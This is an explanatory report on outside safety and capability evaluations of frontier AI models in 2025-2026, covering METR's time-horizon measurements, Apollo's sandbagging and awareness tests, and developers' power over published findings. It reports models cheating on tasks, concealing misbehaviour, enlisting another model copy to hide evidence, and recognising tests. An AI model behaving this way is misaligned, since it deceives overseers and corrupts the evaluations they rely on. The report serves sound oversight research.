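Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by indicating to the model that high scores might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to train the ability away. The model still answered 100% of the questions correctly on two tests and 99.6% on a third. However, in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The high scores are good evidence of ability but weaker evidence that the model would never sandbag, because it may have guessed that Apollo was testing for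 sandbagging.

A shortage of hard tasks widens the margin of error and can make an estimate of a model's ability too high or too low. If the model solves nearly every task, the evaluator learns only that the model's limit lies beyond the test, so any single figure for that limit is an extrapolation.

### GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart of time horizons in April 2026, as an example of cheating. Counting all the model's successes gave a 50% time horizon of roughly 13 hours, meaning that it would be expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

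OpenAI asks evaluators to show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. It also wants reports to specify the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems like these. Most of this advice would help readers of any statement in this field. But OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to report how many days they had or who could change the text, and the developer strongly influences both.

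OpenAI's own account of the GPT-5.4 test identifies the model only by its product name, which leaves the version unclear. It states that the test covered METR's time-horizon tasks and mentions the reliability problem. It does not state what access the evaluator had, how much time the evaluator had, or who controlled the text.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Two months after adding GPT-5.4 to its chart, METR had much more trouble with cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire used for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

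METR ran the model on Time Horizon 1.1, its current set of software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

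| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model's honest runs show how it would have done |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows as much ability as solving the task |

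The same runs can give such different answers partly because of how METR converts successes into hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each task six times and fit a logistic curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A strong model solves almost all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends mostly on the long ones.

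Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds in three without cheating, fails in three without cheating, and cheats in the other four. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If a logistic curve is drawn through the one-hour result and each of these rates in turn, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 7, 16 and 91 hours, respectively.

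Four disputed runs changed the estimate about twelvefold. Nobody gave this model a task longer than 16 hours, so the 91-hour figure comes entirely from extending the curve. At a 70% success rate, the curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% only far beyond the data.

Something similar must have happened with Sol, where the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR reports that discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every usable run of those tasks. METR already had fewer tasks at the long end of the scale than anywhere else.

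METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the data provide practically no upper limit.

The 11.3-hour estimate and its interval of 5 to 40 hours both depend on the assumption that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated. Without that assumption, METR got an estimate of 71 hours, which is outside the interval. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

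The low estimate still has some use. If METR caught nearly all the cheating, Sol could probably do tasks of at least five hours about half the time. But the estimate is a poor basis for ranking models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two treatments would put Sol far ahead of both.

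METR published all three results, which showed how much the result depends on a judgement about cheating. This was the hardest of OpenAI's requests to meet. METR also defined cheating and gave examples. But it didn't publish the number of cheating runs or how they were spread across the tasks, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation or try a fourth treatment, such as counting half of the disputed runs as successes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had at least disclosed the number of cheating runs, which was 14.

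### Why METR still thought Sol could not automate AI research

Although METR had declared its own measurement unreliable, it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR relied on "other benchmark scores" that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

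METR disclosed that it relied on this evidence, but it did not name the benchmarks, give the scores, or say which models it used for comparison. It also did not say whether it had verified OpenAI's results. A model that cheats this often on METR's tasks may also cheat on other benchmarks, so readers needed to know whether OpenAI had checked for cheating.

The trend is weaker evidence about a single model. It gives a reasonable expectation before testing, but one purpose of an outside test is to find models that depart from the trend. METR also did not say what the trend predicted for Sol, although its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a forecast based on the trend.

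The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the best existing models could not automate AI research. Otherwise, Sol could be no better than those models and still be able to automate it. The premise was very likely true in June 2026, and METR may have thought it too obvious to write down.

Later evidence indirectly supports the conclusion. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and reported in November that the company was making about two years of progress in one. Humans remained in control, and much of the acceleration came from researchers using models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If Anthropic's newer internal models had not fully automated research by October, Sol probably could not have done so in June. However, this evidence concerns another company's models, and METR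 did not have it when it wrote about Sol.

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A few similar lines about the missing evidence on Sol, giving the type of each benchmark and whether METR had seen the underlying runs, would have made the conclusion much easier to judge.

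METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities and did less to test its alignment. It noted that the model cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI reported. METR was reassured that people had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power.

That reasoning works for misbehaviour that is about equally visible. It is weaker for a model that hides its intentions well, and METR recognised this. The reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-deployment tests cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access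 to the developer's internal systems.

The Sol statement covers the model version, access, scope, reliability and who controlled the text. METR gives neither dates nor a duration for the evaluation, so readers can't tell whether it lacked the time to repair the tasks and run them again.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but decided not to publish a formal assessment. Anthropic confirms this in the model's system card, which includes a summary that Apollo "co-wrote and endorsed". Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo believed it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It asked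 readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A clean result can be weak evidence that a model is well aligned. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a test then finds no problem. If the test would expose such a model 80% of the time and would never flag a sound one, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2%. If the misaligned model would usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the test would expose it only 8% of the time, the estimate should fall only to just over 9%.

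Readers can therefore infer that Apollo's existing tests did not work well enough on this model in the time available, but not that Apollo withheld an alarming finding or that the model passed. Apollo reported only that the model mentioned being tested at "high levels". A percentage, which Apollo later gave for GPT-5.5, would have helped.

UK AISI studied the same problem in three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It found that the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when UK AISI asked the model which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. When shown a single evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised it as one 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 15% for Sonnet 4.5.

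Opus 4.6 was therefore better at spotting UK AISI's tests but less likely to mention them. An evaluator who counted only the model's remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own tests, and *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* predicts that the trend will continue in later Opus models. The low figure is hard to reconcile with Apollo's "high levels", but the two organisations used different scenarios, and Apollo's may have been easier to recognise.

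Unlike Apollo, UK AISI published a finding on behaviour. It saw no case in which the model sabotaged safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness might have affected this result. Both choices are defensible. UK AISI's approach is more useful to readers because its figures give them some idea of how much to discount the finding. Apollo's refusal to publish a finding prevents anyone from quoting a weak result as reassurance.

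Anthropic later came close to using Apollo's work as evidence of alignment. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 lists the company's claim that its alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, which Anthropic based partly on "external testing". By Apollo's own account, its work can't support that claim, so the claim depends more on UK AISI's results.

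Anthropic gave Apollo's statement its own section and opened it by conceding that the work had produced no conclusive results, so *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* is unfair to complain that Anthropic buried Apollo's failure as a procedural footnote. Its claim that the failure should have been "a flashing alarm" has more merit, as long as the alarm is about the state of testing. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, evaluators will more often have nothing useful to report.

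Apollo's statement explicitly addresses the reliability of its results. It identifies the checkpoints by the dates on which Apollo received them, which also serve as start dates, but gives no end date. It is vague about access and scope because it does not describe the safeguards, say whether Apollo could read the raw chain of thought, or list the tests. It says that Apollo approved the text, but not whether Anthropic could have cut anything.

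### The shortage of long tasks

Sol's cheating damaged METR's results so much partly because METR had few long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had criticized this shortage two months earlier, in April 2026. It argued that METR's intervals were far too wide and that its chart hid this by cutting off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The suite contains 228 tasks, but 82 of them take a person no more than four minutes. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those, so they add almost nothing to an estimate of its limits.

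Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. Running each of them six times gives 30 results, but these are much less informative than results from 30 separate tasks. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third, so repeating those tasks adds little information. If a model reliably solved three of the five longest tasks and never solved the other two, the 95% interval for the share of such tasks it can solve would run from about 15% to 95%.

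METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Replying to the critics, LawrenceC, who works at METR, accepted that the shortage was a real problem and that the limits of Opus 4.6 were beyond what the suite could measure accurately. He disagreed that the intervals were "egregious". Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all models share. If METR's human timings for the long tasks are 30% too high, for example, every model's time horizon will be too high, but the order of the models will stay the same. Two models can therefore differ clearly even though their intervals overlap.

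This is a good defence of comparisons between models. But safety conclusions, such as the one about Sol, are usually about whether one model is below a dangerous level, and an error that all models share still makes that model's figure wrong.

The critics also asked why METR didn't pay for more long tasks. LawrenceC answered that METR was working on it and that money was not the only obstacle. METR had built a set called MirrorCode with Epoch AI, but the new tasks were less representative than the existing ones, and models could solve some of them before the set was finished. Another commenter wrote that the existing human timings had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. That commenter expected tasks to become much harder to build and less informative as they got longer, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained.

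### The products people use

The same critics claimed that METR did not test models inside Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programming tools, and had therefore been underestimating the best systems since May 2025. They were wrong about the testing and corrected their post after a reader pointed out the error.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), published two months earlier, compared the results of running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those from METR's own scaffolds. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the author redrew the results at random many times. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of these redraws, and Codex beat it in 14.5%. METR's scaffold may have been slightly better for GPT-5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

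The author also checked whether the products would have scored higher with more tokens. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its limit of eight million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. However, METR's versions of both products were "still rough around the edges", and Codex might have done better with GPT-5-Codex, a model made for it.

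These results contradict the claim that METR was missing a large gain, at least for two models from 2025. They may not hold for newer models, since compaction helped GPT-5.5 so much in OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI has since asked evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test its models' capabilities. METR had the setup guide for Sol but did not say whether it ran the model in Codex.

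METR's tasks also require the model to work alone, while people, as METR points out, mostly use these tools interactively and often check on the work. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user. METR's time horizons therefore do not measure what a programmer and a model achieve together, so the critics may still be right that the chart misses part of what people can now do with AI.

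Other critics think the chart overstates what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks there. METR itself describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and when it graded their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. The two criticisms are compatible, because a time horizon can be too low for a skilled user with a good tool and too high for a model left alone with a vague assignment.

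In November 2026, METR published new results from a broader set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

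## Who could review, redact or stop a statement

Developers often read an evaluator's warnings about its own results before they are published, but their power over the text varies widely. A confidentiality check removes facts that the developer shared in private, a right of approval lets the developer stop the whole text, and a change of conclusions alters what the evaluator tells readers about the model.

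In the earlier example, a model solved 20 of 50 tasks and refused 15. Suppose the developer privately tells the evaluator that a version without refusals solved 34, and the evaluator concludes that the model can actually solve close to 70% of the tasks. If the developer redacts the 34, readers still get the right conclusion but can't see the evidence for it. If the developer stops publication, readers learn nothing and may not know that a statement was withheld. If the developer persuades the evaluator to write that the model can solve about 40% of the tasks, readers will believe something false.

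A veto can also make the public record misleading even when every published statement is accurate. Suppose evaluators write 20 statements, four of them alarming, and developers stop two of the alarming ones. One in nine of the published statements is then alarming, instead of one in five.

In practice these powers overlap. A developer that is allowed to remove any private information can remove almost all the published evidence for a conclusion, and an evaluator that expects the developer to block the statement may soften its conclusion without being asked.

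### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR's own report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, included a "note on independence". Sato, the METR employee who had answered readers' questions about o3, later wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted further details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR had given OpenAI that interim report on 1 August, six days before publishing its GPT-5 report.

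The checklist was probably the most serious loss. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The exact wording of such answers matters. For example, the later assurance that OpenAI had not directly trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning leaves open whether other training had that effect. The reasoning extracts mattered too, because an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Longer extracts would have let readers form their own impression of that reasoning.

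Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the note and its footnote had already made this clear. He thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. He also agreed that METR should have specified that it tested gpt-5-thinking, so METR itself was responsible for at least one gap in the report.

METR again disclosed OpenAI's right of approval in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and gave more detail in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers were checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions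 about safety. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change that it considered problematic.

Lawyers would have an obvious reason to check the text for trade secrets. It is less clear why communications staff also had to approve it. Their usual concern is the company's reputation, though they may only have been coordinating announcements.

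METR conceded that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish only the parts that depended on information that had since become public. It relied partly on OpenAI's private information when it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and when it trusted OpenAI to catch misbehaviour. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion on either point from the same kind of evidence, OpenAI could have blocked it. It is less clear whether the right covered the time horizons, which METR measured itself but using pre-release access from OpenAI.

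### A veto over a critical review

Anthropic had a broader veto over METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It ran no new tests for the review.

Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would therefore have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

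Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It also objected that the survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which could encourage low estimates. Finally, METR pointed out that full automation is not the only danger, because AI that carried out all the experiments and engineering could speed up progress enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

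METR found the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two versions of the review on 27 April. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood that day, while the updated version assumes Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both and recommended the original.

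The main difference concerns one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted. That person never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted them as believing that the model fell short. In the original review, METR called this a significant issue. It suggested reporting instead that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. In the updated version, METR removed this criticism and a minor one, and wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Someone who read only the updated summary, without its footnote and appendix, would assume that Anthropic had reported the survey correctly from the start.

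Readers of both versions can see that METR dropped the criticism because it expected Anthropic to fix the miscount, and that METR's overall judgement stayed the same. They can also check whether Anthropic made the correction. METR promised a further review if Anthropic made any other changes that affected METR's opinion.

The two versions can't show what happened before 27 April. Anthropic had already seen the list and the draft, so METR may have dropped or softened some criticisms before it finished the "original". It may have had good reason to, for example if Anthropic's replies showed that a criticism was mistaken.

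Anthropic's editorial control was mainly meant for redacting sensitive information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review. It also had a general veto, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so people might have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed it. Anthropic's own risk report relied on internal evidence that it did not publish, and METR did not assess whether that was appropriate.

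The review names all six items. It covers the publicly released Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. METR lists the private documents it saw, dates its work from 6 March to 27 April, and says it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. It also gives specific reasons to doubt the evidence and discloses Anthropic's veto.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

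Later in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which the companies it covers had no right to approve. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR says the companies controlled which non-public facts it could disclose, but not what it concluded. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had approved the disclosures, METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added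 some information after they commented.

But each company could withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication. If five companies had joined and one had withdrawn after reading a damning private report about its monitoring, the public report could have been accurate about the other four and still made the industry look safer than it was. Readers cannot tell whether anything like this happened.

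METR placed a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report. In it, METR certifies that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted no other information important to its conclusions. This assurance depends on METR having correctly judged what was important.

The statement does not guarantee that the companies removed nothing. METR writes in a footnote that several "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims were removed without any note in the text. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. A regulator interested in one company's monitoring, for example, might have needed a detail that METR did not consider highly relevant. Companies could also anonymize information, so a reader may learn that something happened but not at which company.

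The statement also does not cover information that a company never gave METR, or claims that METR decided not to make. In some cases METR held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Careful authors often drop claims they cannot defend, but METR may have been less strict with flattering ones. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it required a relatively strong reason to contest a redaction.

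In *Progress Report March* (2026), a later account for its supporters, METR wrote that the access had allowed it to set limits on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may be true of the technical conclusions, but the report does not repeat the footnote's important caveats about exits, redactions and relationships.

The executive summary states what access METR had, the dates and scope of the assessment, and who controlled the text. It is vague about the model version, referring only to each company's most capable internal models. It is also vague about reliability, because it qualifies the main finding with "plausibly" but gives no specific reason the finding might be wrong.

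### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026 and now lists a second exercise for August to October. Those dates match its study of AI research at Anthropic, so that study is almost certainly the second exercise. It covers one company instead of four, and its focus on how AI accelerates research may explain some of the differences in what the companies redacted.

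Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the study. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information, a right it based on an approach to risk assessment it had published in October. METR's redaction summary does not cover whether Anthropic could have withdrawn without saying so.

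This time the redactions removed much more. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers can't work out why METR chose 80% instead of, say, 50%. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

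METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. According to a German translation of its redaction summary, in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. A right to disclose redactions is less useful in such cases.

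Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The safety argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot judge how many of them safety alone would have required.

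Anthropic did not use its rights to remove a METR conclusion that differed from its own. The company wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but published its view that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

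METR covers all six items across the study and the accompanying review. It gives a date for the models in the review, lists the kinds of internal data it received, and says the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It limits the study to AI's effect on research at Anthropic, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration, and discloses Anthropic's redaction rights.

### Different terms in the same autumn

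METR published other work that autumn on less favourable terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but kept their conclusions. They had begun working with Anthropic before it announced new arrangements for evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

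METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so. METR had more freedom to describe redactions in its work with four companies in the spring.

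| Statement, 2026 | Could the developer stop publication? | Could METR disclose redactions? | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | No, but a company could withdraw early | Yes, and it noted those it considered highly relevant | Some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | Not stated | Not stated |
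| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Yes | It disclosed that there were none | Nothing |
| Summary of the OpenAI monitoring test, October | Not stated | Not independently | Not disclosed |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | Not the overall conclusions | Yes | Much of the strongest evidence |

METR's terms depended on the company, the kind of work and the date of the agreement. Anthropic cut nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, but it cut a great deal from the study whose overall conclusions METR could publish freely. The most likely reason is that the study contained far more information useful to a competitor.

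In mid-October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees access to its internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information. McCandlish described the November study as separate from this arrangement, so the study's heavy redactions do not show how Anthropic will apply the new terms.

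The new terms do not cover every evaluator. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the first level will still need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is at that level.

### Whether evaluators should accept such terms

METR argues mainly that developers will share more if they can trust an evaluator to keep technical details confidential. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents, which an outsider could not have obtained after the release. An evaluator can also reveal a trade secret by accident, so METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to read the text before publication.

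METR also sees these evaluations as prototypes, and argues that a formal oversight relationship would have added friction while both sides were still learning what to share and how to test it. METR at first submitted reports for approval and later published the *Frontier Risk Report* without it, which gives this argument some support, although the terms did not improve everywhere. METR said explicitly that the public should not rely on the Sol evaluation as robust oversight or accountability.

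The first objection to these terms is that the understanding about Sol was informal. OpenAI kept the legal right to block some conclusions and might use it under pressure. Readers also have to trust METR's statement that the review did not change its conclusions. They could check this if METR published the text it first submitted, with only the confidential facts blacked out. METR came close to this by publishing both versions of its May review, but comparing those versions shows the effect of Anthropic's expected corrections, not of its comments on earlier drafts.

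A second objection is that evaluators depend on the companies for access. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about independence because the companies choose who reviews them. A reader who commented on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. If that is right, removing the formal veto solves only part of the problem, because a company can still decline to work with METR again.

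Anthropic let METR call the company's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic held a veto, and it later let METR suggest that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Criticism that a developer could have stopped is especially credible because the developer had good reason to challenge it. But in both cases METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. No developer in this record has yet had to decide whether to let METR publish the opposite conclusion.

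## Outside testing reported only by the developer, or not at all

METR could negotiate over its statements because it planned to publish them. The public knows of other outside tests only from a line in a developer's document or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, not from the evaluator.

### OpenAI's answers about o3

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, asked developers whether independent organisations had tested their models for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI listed five testers for its reasoning model o3.

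| Tester | What it tested, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| US AISI | Cyber and biological capabilities |
| UK AISI | Cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomy capabilities, plus an early version of the safeguards |
| METR | General autonomous capabilities and reward hacking |
| Pattern Labs | Evasion, simulated network attacks and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and strategic deception |

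OpenAI wrote in its reply that the assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But its o3 system card had described METR's work as covering "earlier checkpoints". Either METR also received a launch candidate and the card omitted this, or OpenAI's general statement isn't true of every tester. The reply doesn't identify which model version any result came from.

When asked for the highest level of access it had given, OpenAI selected three levels, the highest of which was a "helpful-only" or base model. At least one tester therefore had a model without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI didn't say which tester. The card's passage on METR mentions only some internal results and context, so it doesn't show whether METR was that tester.

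OpenAI answered "more than two weeks" for the longest continuous access to o3, although "more than three weeks" was also an option. So no outside tester, including the two governments' institutes, had the model continuously for more than three weeks. METR's 15 days (three weeks by its own count) must have been at or near the maximum.

METR published its own report on o3. OpenAI's reply lists what the two government institutes tested, but it gives no findings and mentions no report by either institute. Four months before o3's release, the two had published a long joint report on o1. OpenAI says that it includes testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and that it has the final say over what goes into a card. Testers can publish freely about tests they run on the released model, but pre-release results are confidential or need OpenAI's approval.

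The reply gives the scope, the kinds of access and who controlled the text. It identifies the launch candidates but is vague about the early checkpoints. It is also vague about time, giving only a range for one unidentified tester, and it does not cover the reliability of any result.

Two other companies gave much shorter answers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected "yes", then explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. xAI's answer is more informative, because an intention to share a model doesn't establish that anyone tested it.

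### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its unnamed testers

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this broke the company's public commitments, a suggestion Google called "inaccurate". The campaign group PauseAI records what followed in its timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 9 April Google told Fortune that the model had been tested before release, but it did not answer direct questions about UK AISI's part in the testing. The card Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. An update on 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them, and neither did further reports up to June.

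In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google, in an open letter published by PauseAI, of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it signed in 2024. They complained that the Gemini 2.5 model card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies took part. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. Google also said that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that this was true of Gemini 2.5.

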